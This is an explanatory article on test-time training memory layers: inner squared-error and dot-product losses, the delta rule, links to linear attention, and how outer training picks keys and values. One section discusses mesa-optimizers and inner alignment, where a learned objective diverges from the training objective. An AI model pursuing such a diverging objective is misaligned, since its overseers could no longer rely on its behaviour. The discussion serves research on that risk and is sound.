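# Hand-Specified and Meta-Learned Inner Losses in Test-Time Memory Architectures

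## Two nested training loops and the objectives they serve

A test-time memory architecture is a neural network for sequences, usually text, in which some layers contain a second, much smaller network that keeps training while the model processes its input. This small network serves as the model's memory. As the text goes by, the layer computes an error score, called the loss, and uses gradient descent to shift the small network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Ordinary training sets the rest of the model's weights beforehand, and they stay fixed when people use the model.

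Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built layers of this kind and called them TTT (test-time training) layers. Researchers at Google followed with Titans, Atlas and a design framework called MIRAS. In all of these, designers write the formula for the small network's loss by hand, while the whole model trains on a different loss, usually the error in predicting the next word. One model therefore contains two training processes with different objectives. This interests AI safety researchers, who have long worried that a trained model may end up pursuing an objective other than the one it was trained on.

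### Why keep text in weights

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Transformer, the dominant design, uses attention to handle earlier tokens. It stores two vectors for each token and compares every new token with this growing list. According to Sun and colleagues, attention does work proportional to t for the t-th token, whereas a recurrent network, which keeps overwriting a state of fixed size, does the same amount of work for every token. Over a whole text, attention's work grows with the square of the length, so doubling the text quadruples the work. The problem is worse for AI agents on long tasks, because their context keeps growing. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that fetching old material from an external store doesn't avoid this work, because the fetched text has to go back into the context.

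A fixed-size state takes little compute to use, but everything the model has read must fit into it. Sun and colleagues compared a Transformer with Mamba, a popular recurrent model, on texts of 32,000 tokens. The Transformer's predictions kept improving throughout, while Mamba's stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, presumably because its state could not make use of more context.

Sun and colleagues start from the observation that ordinary training compresses an enormous dataset into a fixed number of weights. They apply the same idea to the input text by making the state the weights of a small model and each update a training step. These are the memory weights, W, which much of the literature calls fast weights, a term that is decades old. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes the older arrangement as a slow "programmer" network that updates a fast-changing matrix as inputs arrive. Sun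 and colleagues tried two forms of memory, a single square matrix and a two-layer network whose hidden layer is four times as wide as its input. Both stay the same size however long the text is.

Compression still reduces recall. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) trained several recurrent models and a Transformer on the same data, each with one billion parameters. On tasks that require recalling facts from the context, their own fixed-memory design scored 41.8, the best of the recurrent models, while the Transformer scored 52.3. Many current designs therefore combine a memory layer with attention over a limited window of recent tokens.

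### One token through the layer

A token reaches a memory layer as a vector x. Three learned matrices map x to key, value and query vectors. The memory trains to produce the value when given the key as input, and the layer uses the query to read from the memory.

The layer now runs the memory network on the key and compares the output with the value. The inner loss measures the mismatch, typically as the squared distance between the two. The layer computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the memory weights and moves the weights one step in the direction that reduces the loss. A learned function often sets the step size from the token itself. A token whose value the memory already produces correctly gives a small gradient and hardly changes the weights, while an unexpected token changes them more. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) calls the gradient a measure of surprise.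 Titans also shrinks the old weights by a token-dependent factor, called a retention gate, so that stale content fades.

The layer then reads from the updated memory by running it on the query, without changing the weights, and passes the result to the rest of the network. If a later token produces a query close to an earlier token's key, the memory should return something close to the earlier token's value. Researchers call this kind of inner loss key-value binding. Most describe this process as storage and retrieval, though *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) disputes that description.

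Real systems rarely process tokens strictly one at a time, because each step would have to wait for the one before, and modern chips are fast only when they do many operations in parallel. Sun and colleagues compute the gradients for 16 tokens together. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses blocks of 4,096 tokens in its language models and updates the memory once per block. Every token in a block reads the weights left by the previous block, so a token's own update can only help tokens in later blocks. Within a block, windowed attention lets each token use information from recent tokens.

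### The reset

At the end of each sequence, the model discards its memory weights. It begins the next sequence from the same starting weights W₀, which ordinary training sets in most designs. Because of this reset, the model retains nothing from the documents it has already processed.

For this reason, *ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "test time memorization" instead of "test-time training". It notes that typically no lasting learning or skill carries over to a new context "once the memory is cleared". *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes sequence-specific memory from changes to the pretrained weights. The objection to the older name is reasonable, but the name is still in common use.

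How much the reset restrains a model depends on what counts as one sequence, which is up to whoever runs the model. Contexts reached more than two million tokens in the Titans experiments and ten million in the Atlas experiments, which allows a very large number of updates before the weights return to W₀.

### What each loop changes

The inner loop trains the memory weights on the current sequence. The outer loop is the ordinary training of the rest of the model across many sequences, usually on next-token prediction. Its loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The outer loop stops when training ends, but the inner loop keeps running when the model is in use.

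| Part of the model | What sets it | Does it change while a finished model reads? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory weights W | Inner loop, starting from W₀ | Yes, until the reset |
| Starting weights W₀ | Outer loop, in most designs | No |
| Matrices that produce key, value and query | Outer loop | No |
| Functions that compute step size and retention gate | Outer loop | No, though their outputs vary by token |
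| Remaining layers of the network | Outer loop | No |
| Formula of the inner loss | The designer | No |

During training, the model reads a text, updating its memory as it goes, and makes predictions. The outer loop then traces each prediction error back through what the layer read from memory, the memory weights at that moment, and the earlier updates that produced those weights, to the matrices that made the keys and values. Each inner update already contains a gradient, so the outer loop must take gradients of gradients, a standard technique in meta-learning (the branch of machine learning that trains systems to learn). In a layer that updates at every token, a bad prediction at token 900 can therefore change how the model later turns tokens like number 50 into keys and values.

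The inner loop treats the projection matrices as constants, and both the TTT and the Titans papers call them hyperparameters of the inner loss. With key-value binding, the inner update only reduces the mismatch between the memory's output and the value, and it contains no information about whether the model predicted the next token correctly. Cai and colleagues write that "the two loops optimize different quantities". Whether reducing the mismatch helps the model depends on the outer loop having chosen suitable keys and values. *METTA* (2026) describes the outer loop as learning how to construct a useful update rule, which the inner loop then applies.

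*It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MIRAS, calls the inner loss the "attentional bias". In MIRAS, this loss is one of four choices a designer makes, along with the memory network's architecture, the retention gate and the update algorithm.

### Optimizers that training finds and optimizers that people build

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the safety vocabulary for a model with an optimizer inside it. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Good results alone don't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the searching. Ordinary training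 is an optimizer because it searches through possible network weights. The paper calls it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective, which for a language model is usually low next-token loss. If the network that training finds also runs a search of this kind, it is a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and the criterion it searches by is its mesa-objective.

Inner alignment is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. (Whether the base objective matches what people wanted is a separate problem, outer alignment.) A mismatch can survive training because training selects a network based on its outputs, not on the objective that produced them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors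 and red furniture, the first objective would lead the agent to a door and the second to the furniture.

A memory layer runs gradient descent on an explicit loss, so it fits Hubinger and colleagues' account of optimizers, which includes learning algorithms. One step per token is not much search, but Sun and colleagues found that a single step lowered the inner loss on the current token in the first three TTT layers of a model with 125 million parameters. In the same layers, they found that the gap between the updated memory and the original W₀ widened as the text went on.

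Yet the term "mesa-optimizer" fits the layer poorly, because engineers designed this optimizer and training did not find it. Hubinger and colleagues say that the mesa-objective "is not specified directly by the programmers", but programmers do directly specify the inner loss of a TTT layer. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) use the term the same way as Hubinger and colleagues in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained Transformers to predict synthetic sequences and found a mechanism, spread over several layers, that behaved like gradient descent on an objective of its own. They chose the term "mesa-optimizer" to stress that the model had acquired this mechanism in training, without anyone designing it. To find it, they had to work out what such a mechanism would look like and then probe the trained networks' internal activity. In a TTT layer, the inner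 loss is written in the code. Sun and colleagues' sample code defines it in three lines, two that compute the key and the value and a third that returns the mean squared error between the memory's output and the value.

Some models already had built-in optimizers by 2019. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a game-playing agent designed to search a tree of possible futures, and Universal Planning Networks, which have gradient descent built in. They also suggested that hard-coding the optimization might let people specify or train the mesa-objective directly, and a hand-written inner loss raises the same hope. Discussing that hope requires broadening "mesa-objective" to cover the objective of any optimizer inside a trained model, whether people designed the optimizer or training produced it. In this broader sense, a key-value loss is a mesa-objective that differs from next-token prediction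 from the start of training. The kind of difference that matters for safety is divergence, meaning one that changes how the model behaves, especially on inputs unlike its training data.

Reading the loss in the code has limited value because that loss governs only one layer's memory. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for a whole network and warn against picturing a little agent inside it. A network with a dozen of these layers could, as a whole, be running some other search that nobody wrote, or no search at all. Even within the layer, the loss requires only that the memory's output for a key be close to a value, and the outer loop determines what the keys and values contain.

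MesaNet's inner loss can be described as either hand-specified or learned. Its designers wrote the loss, a squared error over all the tokens so far, and the solver that minimizes it. But von Oswald and colleagues say that training on next-token prediction discovers the test-time objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves". This raises the question of what training still chooses when people write the inner loss.

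## The squared-error loss and the memory update it produces

In the paper that introduced MIRAS, Behrouz and colleagues found that most existing sequence models that fit this description use one of two inner losses, either the squared error between the memory's output and the value or the dot product of the two. Designers have also tried others, such as p-norm and Huber losses. The gradient follows from the loss and the kind of memory, and when the memory is a single matrix, the resulting update fits on one line.

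### One gradient step

Let the memory be a matrix W, so that its output for a key k is the vector Wk. The squared-error loss, with a factor of one half that tidies the derivative, is

L = ½‖Wk − v‖²

Write e for the error, Wk − v. The weight in row i and column j of W affects only the i-th entry of the error, in proportion to the j-th entry of the key. The derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is therefore eᵢkⱼ, and the matrix of all these derivatives is the outer product ekᵀ. A gradient step subtracts this matrix, multiplied by the step size η:

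W_new = W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 and which signal-processing engineers know as least mean squares. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber built it into a modern sequence layer, now called DeltaNet, in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). They describe it as an edit. The layer looks up the value that the memory currently returns for the key, blends it with the new value, and stores the blend. Running the updated memory on the same key confirms this:

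W_new k = Wk − η‖k‖²(Wk − v)

For a key of length 1, the new output is 1 − η times the old output plus η times the new value, so a step size of 1 replaces the old output completely. If η‖k‖² exceeds 2, the step overshoots so far that the error grows, so designers have to control the step size and key length.

The dot-product loss is

L = −(Wk)·v

It is low when the output is long and points the same way as the value. Its derivative with respect to one weight is −vᵢkⱼ, so the step is

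W_new = W + ηvkᵀ

Researchers call this the Hebbian rule, after Donald Hebb's idea that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) connects it to the correlation matrix memories that Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972. With η = 1, it is the update of linear attention, which takes less computation than ordinary attention. *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (2025) derives both rules from their losses in this way.

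W does not appear in the Hebbian gradient, so the layer writes the same amount whether the memory is empty or already returns exactly the right value, and repeated writes never shrink. The loss also has no minimum, since doubling W doubles any positive score.

### A key that returns with a new value

A story puts a character in Paris and later moves her to Rome. If the layer produces the same key both times but different values, what should the memory return for that key afterwards?

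In this example, a 2-by-2 memory W starts at zero, the step size is 0.5 and the key is (1, 0). The text first pairs this key with the value (0.6, 0.8), then with (0, 1). The key selects the first column of W, so the memory returns that column, and the other column stays at zero. The last row of the table shows the result if the text then pairs the key with (0, 1) again.

| First column of W | Squared error | Dot product |
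|---|---|---|
| At the start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After the value (0.6, 0.8) | (0.30, 0.40) | (0.30, 0.40) |
| After the value (0, 1) | (0.15, 0.70) | (0.30, 0.90) |
| After the value (0, 1) again | (0.075, 0.85) | (0.30, 1.40) |

The first write is the same under both rules, because an empty memory outputs zero and each rule adds half of the value. When (0, 1) arrives, the squared-error memory returns (0.30, 0.40). The new value minus this output is (−0.30, 0.60), and adding half of that difference to the output gives (0.15, 0.70). The Hebbian memory instead adds half of (0, 1) to what it holds.

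After these two writes, the Hebbian memory is slightly closer to the new value, at a distance of 0.32 against 0.34, because a step size of 0.5 takes the delta rule only halfway. On the repeat, the delta rule halves its distance to 0.17, while the Hebbian memory overshoots and ends up 0.50 away. It will move another half unit with every further repeat, and its leftover 0.30 from the Paris value never goes away. Behrouz and colleagues note more generally that Hebbian writing only adds, so the memory can overflow. A retention gate would make the leftover fade along with everything else in the memory, whereas the delta rule removes only what the memory returns for the recurring key.

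Real keys rarely match exactly. A delta-rule write changes the memory's output for any query q by −η(Wk − v)(k·q), so the output changes a lot for queries similar to the key and not at all for orthogonal ones. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that under both rules the overlap between keys alone controls this interference. A 64-dimensional space holds at most 64 mutually orthogonal keys, and Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber argue that linear attention can exceed its capacity once the sequence is longer than the key dimension. The delta rule has the same limit. It repairs the damage when a key recurs, which is why, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, DeltaNet generally has to process a pair several times before it reduces its error. Their MesaNet layer, which solves for the best matrix at every token, can store a new pair the first time it appears.

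### Memories with several layers

With a deeper memory the loss formula stays as it was, with the network's output f(k) in place of Wk. Backpropagation supplies the gradient. For a two-layer memory f(k) = W₂σ(W₁k), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry, write h = σ(W₁k) for the hidden activations and e = f(k) − v for the error. The gradients are

- for W₂: ehᵀ
- for W₁: [σ′(W₁k) ⊙ W₂ᵀe]kᵀ

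where σ′ is the derivative of σ and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The output layer follows the delta rule with h in the role of the key. The layer below it gets an error signal that has passed backwards through W₂, so the change that a token makes to W₁ depends on what W₂ already holds. More layers repeat the same pattern. *ParaTTT* (2026) uses a memory of this kind with an adjustable number of layers, each with its own step size computed from the token.

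A memory with a hidden layer loses some of the matrix memory's simple behaviour. Two orthogonal keys can produce similar hidden activations, so writing to one may disturb the value stored for the other. Reading a key after a single step also no longer returns a simple blend of the old and new values. The step must be small enough to lower the loss. Sun and colleagues tried base step sizes of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept the largest that remained stable, which was 1 for their matrix memory and 0.1 for their two-layer memory.

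The dot-product loss extends in the same way, with −v replacing e. Its gradient now depends on the current weights, through h and W₂, but it still contains no comparison between the output and the value.

### When squared error gives linear attention

The delta rule computes each token's gradient at the weights left by the previous token's update. Sun and colleagues also considered batch gradient descent, which computes every token's gradient at the starting weights W₀ and sums them. They prove in Theorem 1 that a linear memory trained this way on the squared error, starting from W₀ = 0, produces the same outputs as linear attention.

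The proof is short. With the half-squared error, the gradient for token s is (W₀kₛ − vₛ)kₛᵀ. Since W₀ is zero, this is just −vₛkₛᵀ. Taking a step of size 1 for each token up to t gives

Wₜ = Σₛ vₛkₛᵀ

and reading the memory with the query qₜ gives

zₜ = Wₜqₜ = Σₛ vₛ(kₛ·qₜ)

Each earlier value is weighted by the dot product of its key with the query, which is the simplest form of linear attention. Sun and colleagues omit the factor of ½ in the loss, so their theorem has a step size of ½. In their experiments, their implementation of linear attention and the equivalent TTT layer both reached a perplexity of 15.23 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better). *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* extends the equivalence to some deep memories.

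The theorem holds because batch gradient descent computes every gradient at W = 0, where the memory is empty and has no existing prediction to correct. The squared error and the dot product have the same gradient at that point. The code uses the squared error, but the dot product would produce the same updates, so nobody could tell from the updates alone which loss was used.

Layers that process tokens in blocks fall between the Hebbian update and the token-by-token squared-error update. If both writes in the worked example fell in the first block, the squared-error memory would end at (0.30, 0.90), like the Hebbian one, because each write would be computed without the other. With one-token blocks, and without the normalization and shortcut connection that Sun and colleagues add to the memory network, their linear layer is DeltaNet.

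Block size strongly affects performance. In a model with 125 million parameters, going from one batch of 2,048 tokens to blocks of 16 cut perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain of any change between linear attention and the final design. Smaller blocks lowered perplexity further but ran more slowly.

### Softmax attention as a kernel estimator

Theorem 2 brings in softmax attention, the kind that Transformers use. It replaces the memory network with a Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a statistical method from the 1960s that keeps all its training data and predicts by averaging. For a query q, it returns

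f(q) = Σₛ κ(kₛ, q)vₛ / Σₛ κ(kₛ, q)

where κ is a kernel, meaning a function that scores how similar two vectors are. If κ(k, q) is the exponential of k·q, this is the softmax attention formula, and the proof consists of substituting one into the other.

"Training" here means adding a pair to a list, with no memory weights or gradient steps, so Sun and colleagues had to widen their definition of a TTT layer to include anything with a procedure for training and one for predicting. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't lead to a different implementation of attention.

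The weighted average above still minimizes a squared error. For each query q, it is the vector m that minimizes Σₛ κ(kₛ, q)‖vₛ − m‖², as setting the derivative to zero shows. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) derives softmax attention this way, but requires the kernel to be a function of the distance between key and query. The exponential of a dot product meets this condition only if all keys and queries have the same norm. The derivation therefore offers another reason to normalize keys and queries, which engineers already do to stabilize the training of large Transformers. Sun and colleagues accept kernels that don't meet the condition, citing an older statistical tradition of using asymmetric kernels.

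### One family of regression problems

Wang and colleagues extend this reasoning to a large part of the field. In their framework, a layer stores its input by approximately solving a regression problem, which means finding a function m that minimizes

½ Σᵢ γᵢ‖vᵢ − m(kᵢ)‖²

over the pairs seen so far. A designer chooses the weights γᵢ, which say how much each pair counts, the class of functions that m can come from, and the algorithm that does the minimizing. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) starts from the same framework.

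| Layer | Weight on past pairs | Form of the memory | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Equal | Matrix | One gradient step on all pairs at once, from zero |
| Gated linear attention, Mamba-2 | Lower for older pairs | Matrix | One gradient step on all pairs at once, from zero |
| DeltaNet | Equal | Matrix | One gradient step per token |
| Gated DeltaNet | Equal, with a penalty on large memory weights | Matrix | One gradient step per token |
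| Recursive least squares | Equal | Matrix | Exact solution |
| TTT layers | Equal | Matrix or small network | One gradient step per token or block |
| Softmax attention | Higher for keys close to the query | A constant, fitted anew for each query | Exact solution |

If the rows of K are the keys, the rows of V are the values, and there are enough varied keys, the matrix memory that minimizes the squared error is VᵀK(KᵀK)⁻¹. Linear attention saves computation by keeping VᵀK and dropping the inverse, which corrects for correlations between the dimensions of the keys. This makes the memory less accurate unless the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

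The algorithm column matters because the delta rule's ability to overwrite old facts, the main argument for it in the Paris and Rome case, comes from the algorithm and not from the total loss. In the worked example, the exact solution with equal weights is the plain average of the two values, (0.30, 0.90), because the order of the pairs doesn't affect the regression problem. Softmax attention returns the same average because the two stored keys are identical. The delta rule's result is closer to the newer value only because it takes its steps in order.

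That also means the delta rule may never converge. If the text kept alternating between the two values, a delta-rule memory with a step size of 0.5 would eventually swing between about (0.40, 0.87) and (0.20, 0.93), on either side of the regression answer.

### Whether the layers perform regression

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data, using layers with no trained parameters. They generated 256 keys of 64 dimensions, each a slightly shrunken and noisy copy of the one before, and made the sequence change quickly for the first quarter and slowly after that. The value for each key was the next key, scaled to length 1, so the task resembled next-token prediction. Each layer processed the sequence once, predicting values it had not yet stored.

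Linear attention did worst, as the theory predicts for correlated keys. Exact least squares did not adapt after the change because it kept giving the early data full weight. Softmax attention adapted quickly, and a variant that fits a local line instead of a local constant adapted even better.

The experiment shows that these formulas perform regression, some of them badly, when given suitable keys and values. It can't show what happens inside a trained language model. It also didn't include DeltaNet or a TTT layer, so none of the tested layers took gradient steps token by token.

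A second test used trained models with a single memory layer and 64-dimensional keys. The models read a series of cue-and-response pairs and then had to give the response to a cue they had already seen. With 64 distinct pairs, linear attention solved the task regardless of sequence length. With 128 pairs it could not, because that many keys can't all be at right angles to each other in 64 dimensions, but exact least squares still succeeded.

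The best evidence on the delta rule itself comes from tabular data. In *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026) trained models to read labelled rows and predict the labels of new ones. Row order carries no information in these tables, so a layer that solves the regression problem should approach a stable answer as rows accumulate. The training tables had at most 1,000 rows. On real datasets of up to that size, DeltaNet scored 0.886, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This was the highest score among layers with a fixed-size memory and close to softmax attention's 0.890.

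DeltaNet's performance fell sharply on synthetic tables more than two to four times longer than those in training. To test whether its memory was too small, Schnurr and colleagues froze the trained model and used gradient descent to search directly for memory weights that let the whole model fit 128,000 rows. With the weights they found, DeltaNet outperformed their softmax attention model, so its memory was large enough, but its updates had failed to find weights that good.

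Schnurr and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the step sizes. Since the 1950s, theorists have recommended shrinking the steps so that a noisy process of this kind converges. DeltaNet had learned to shrink them over 1,000 rows, but they stayed too large beyond that. Multiplying the learned step size at row t by 256/(t + 256) let the model keep improving past its training length, with only minor declines in performance on very long tables. Both versions use the same squared-error loss, so the improvement came entirely from the change in step sizes.

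## How outer training chooses what the memory must predict

In the Paris and Rome example, the keys and values were given. In a trained model, they come from matrices trained by the outer loop, and these matrices determine which quantities the squared error compares. Two models with identical inner-loss code can therefore store quite different things in memory.

### From copying a token to a learned task

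Sun and colleagues build their inner loss in stages. They begin with a memory that has to reproduce the token's own vector x:

ℓ(W; x) = ‖f(x̃; W) − x‖²

Here f is the memory network and x̃ is a corrupted copy of x. The input is corrupted because the memory could otherwise reach zero loss by copying it. The memory must instead learn how the entries of x are related so that it can fill in what is missing. At this stage, the layer has no parameters for the outer loop to train.

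In earlier work on test-time training, designers chose by hand how to damage the input and what to restore, for example by adding noise or hiding patches of an image. In a 2023 forerunner of the TTT paper, Sun and colleagues call two tasks aligned if getting better at one improves performance on the other. They describe finding an aligned task as an art that combines ingenuity with trial and error. They object that ingenuity doesn't grow with more data and compute, so they let the outer loop find the task.

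In the 2024 paper, this takes two learned matrices. One of them, θ_K, replaces the hand-made damage, and the other, θ_V, decides which part of the token the memory has to produce:

ℓ(W; x) = ‖f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖²

The products θ_K x and θ_V x are the key and the value. Both usually have fewer entries than x, so θ_K leaves some of the token out of the memory's input, and θ_V leaves what isn't worth remembering out of its target. Every choice of matrices defines a different reconstruction task, and Sun and colleagues write that the outer loop "can be interpreted as selecting a task from this family". Behrouz and colleagues use the same loss in Titans, with matrices named W_K and W_V. Both papers call these matrices "hyperparameters", a word that normally refers to a handful of settings that people pick before training, but here gradient descent sets their values.

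The 2023 version shows that inner losses with different targets can produce the same first update. It kept the whole token x as the target and put a learned decoder after the memory, which gives the loss ½‖θ_gᵀWθ_K x − x‖² for a matrix memory. One gradient step of size 1 from W = 0 writes (θ_g x)(θ_K x)ᵀ. A layer with no decoder that predicts the projection θ_g x directly would write the same thing. The decoder improved results slightly, but Sun and colleagues later dropped it because it made training less stable and required a lot of computation.

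### How a prediction error reaches the target

The simplest case has a matrix memory that starts at zero, a single write and a single later read. With the half-squared error, the write leaves W = η(θ_V x)kᵀ in memory. Reading it with a query q returns

z = η(k·q)θ_V x

Let L be the outer loss, and let g = dL/dz, the direction in which a change to z would raise L fastest. By the chain rule,

dL/dθ_V = η(k·q)gxᵀ

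An outer step of size α subtracts α times this matrix from θ_V. The value that the same token produces therefore changes by

−αη(k·q)‖x‖²g

If the query resembles the key, the target moves against g, in the direction that would have made the later output more useful. If the two are orthogonal, this read contributes no gradient to θ_V. If k·q is negative, the memory returns the value with its sign reversed, so the target moves along g instead, which also lowers L.

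The size of the inner loss does not appear in this gradient. The outer loop changes the target only through the effect of later reads on the prediction. If it instead minimized the inner loss, it could set θ_V to zero, and an empty memory would then match every target perfectly.

The same calculation for the key matrix gives dL/dθ_K = η(g·v)qxᵀ, where v is the value. When retrieving v would lower the outer loss, g·v is negative and training moves the key towards the query, or away from it when retrieving v would raise the loss.

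In a real text, many reads depend on each write, and the outer gradient sums their contributions. In layers that read after writing, these include the read at the token's own position, so a token's value also affects the output there.

Because the outer task enters only through g, changing that task changes what the same formula stores. *VITA* (2025) uses the loss above to adapt a model that processes images and text. Its outer loop trains the two projections to improve estimates of a value function, which in reinforcement learning scores how good a situation is. The memory therefore keeps whatever helps estimate that score.

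The gap between the inner and outer tasks is wider in *ChangeT³* (2026), which evaluates networks that mark what has changed between satellite images of a place taken on two dates. The outer loop trains on human-made maps of the changes. Each memory trains on one image at a time, and its targets are learned value projections, connected to the maps only through the outer gradient. The inner loss, a dot product, therefore involves no comparison between the two dates, even though that comparison is the network's main task.

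### Differentiating through an inner gradient step

When the memory doesn't start at zero or has several layers, there is no such tidy formula for z, but the route from the prediction error to the target stays the same. After one inner step the outer loss is

L(W₀ − η∇ℓ(W₀; x))

The target matrix θ_V appears only inside the inner gradient ∇ℓ, so the outer loop needs gradients of gradients to train it. Sun and colleagues point out that without any inner steps, the matrices that define the inner task would not affect the prediction.

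Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ViT³*, split this second derivative into three factors. Writing v̂ for the memory's output, they are

- how v̂ changes with the memory weights,
- how the inner error signal ∂ℓ/∂v̂ changes with the target v,
- how v changes with θ_V.

The middle factor depends on the loss formula. For the half-squared error, the error signal is v̂ − v, so changing the target v changes the signal by the same amount in the opposite direction. For the absolute error, the signal is the sign of v̂ − v. A small change to the target almost never flips that sign, so the middle factor is zero nearly everywhere and θ_V gets hardly any training.

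Han and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Accuracy was 79.2% with squared error and 76.5% with absolute error. A hybrid that behaves like squared error for small mismatches and like absolute error for large ones reached 78.1%, between the two, as their explanation predicts. But absolute error also changes the writes, since it discards the size of each mismatch, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Training with squared error while keeping θ_V frozen at its random starting values would separate them.

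If this explanation is right, the network reaches a respectable 76.5% even though its targets have barely trained. The keys, the queries and all the other layers still learn under absolute error, and they can adapt to whatever targets the memory has.

### One token, two possible targets

Suppose a model is reading a review, and each word's vector has two entries, one for how favorable the word is and one for how formal. "Superb" is (0.9, 0.4) and "awesome" is (0.9, −0.7). To keep the arithmetic short, let the value θ_V x be a single number, the memory a single weight w, and the key 1 for both words. Each word goes into its own memory, which starts at w = 0. The loss is ½(w − θ_V x)² and the step size is 0.5.

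| θ_V | Target for "superb" | Memory after "superb" | Target for "awesome" | Memory after "awesome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.7 | −0.35 |

With θ_V = (1, 0), the memory stores how favorable the word was, but not enough to tell which of the two words it was. With θ_V = (0, 1), it stores formality and loses the reviewer's opinion. The loss formula, the step size and the memory are the same in both rows.

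Outer training chooses among them based on what the model must later output. Suppose the model must output how favorable the word was, it reads the memory with the query 1, and the outer loss is half the squared error of that output. Suppose also that both features average zero across the training texts and are uncorrelated. Setting the average outer gradient to zero then gives θ_V = (2, 0). If the model had to output formality instead, the result would be (0, 2).

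The outer loop learns the 2 because each inner step moves the memory only halfway to its target. For "superb" the target is now 1.8, twice the true value, so one step from zero gives the correct prediction of 0.9. This target works only if the memory stops there. A second inner step on the same word would move w to 1.35, which would reduce the inner loss from 0.405 to about 0.10 but leave the prediction off by 0.45. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* reports a similar pattern in trained models, where extra inner steps at test time made performance worse, although the toy case shows only one way this could happen.

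In this example, η and θ_V affect the result through their product, so doubling the target makes up for halving the step, and reversing the target would make up for a write with the wrong sign.

### How much the family contains

The value the memory must predict is a linear function of x. If x has 1,000 entries and the value has 64, at least 936 independent directions of x have no effect on that value.

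x is the raw token only in the first layer. In later layers, it holds whatever the earlier layers have computed from the token and the text before it, which could include the topic, the speaker's name or a guess at the next word. The projection only has to select such a feature. The earlier layers also learn to supply it, because the outer gradient continues through θ_V into x, where its contribution is η(k·q)θ_Vᵀg. In effect, the target can be any function of the preceding text that the earlier layers can compute and outer training can find.

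Titans makes the layer more flexible by applying a nonlinear function when computing keys, values and queries, and by following each projection with a short convolution that mixes in a few neighboring tokens. In one version of Titans, the memory trains on the output of an attention layer that has already combined the current stretch of text with material retrieved from the memory. What the memory must learn next therefore depends partly on what it just returned. Some models in *Nested Learning* go further and have memories generate their own values.

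A small change to the inputs can change the task a layer performs, even when the inner loss is still key-value regression. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the key at each position is the previous token, and the value and query are both the current token. When "Matata" follows "Hakuna", the layer stores "Matata" under the key "Hakuna". When "Hakuna" appears again, it serves as the query and the memory returns "Matata", so the layer recalls which token came next last time. A convolution that looks back one position is enough to set this up, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why purely recurrent language models get much worse without their short convolutions.

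*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes key-value binding, arguing that a target computed from the current token makes the memory store that token, when language modeling needs the next one. Its Theorem 1 covers a token that appeared earlier in the text with a certain successor and now appears again. If different tokens have nearly orthogonal vectors, storing the successor raises the score of the correct next token by a guaranteed amount. Storing the token itself barely raises that score, because the memory then returns the token the model has just read.

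The theorem compares two fixed targets, each stored under a key from the current token. No choice of θ_V could fix the worse target, because which token follows which varies from text to text. But shifting the key by one position, as in the "Hakuna" example, gives the pairing Feng and colleagues want without changing the loss or the target, and earlier layers can learn this shift. So their criticism fully applies only where nothing earlier in the network has mixed neighboring tokens into the key or the value. This is true of the targets in their own design, which come from the raw token vectors and not from the layer's input. They therefore compute the target with a learned convolution that can include tokens after the current one, followed by a learned projection. In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they found that both parts were necessary, the convolution mainly for long texts and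 the projection mainly for short ones.

Outer training may not find a good task even when the family contains one. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) added fast weights to an existing model with four billion parameters and varied only how the layer constructs its target. Three versions used a learned convolution over the layer's vectors at five or more nearby positions. The fourth used a learned projection of only the next position's vector. They evaluated all four on RULER, a synthetic benchmark for retrieval from long texts.

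| Length of text | Three convolution targets | Next position alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 86.9 to 87.6 | 92.8 |
| 16,000 tokens | 68.9 to 73.3 | 82.4 |
| 32,000 tokens | 69.9 to 72.9 | 77.8 |

Two of the three convolutions had the next position within their window. They could have come close to the winning target by learning near-zero weights for the other positions, but evidently they didn't. The extra training was short for a language model, at two billion tokens, and a longer run might have closed some of the gap. The designer's choice of target family made a difference of five points or more, even though the outer loop could adjust the target within that family.

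### What the formula still rules out

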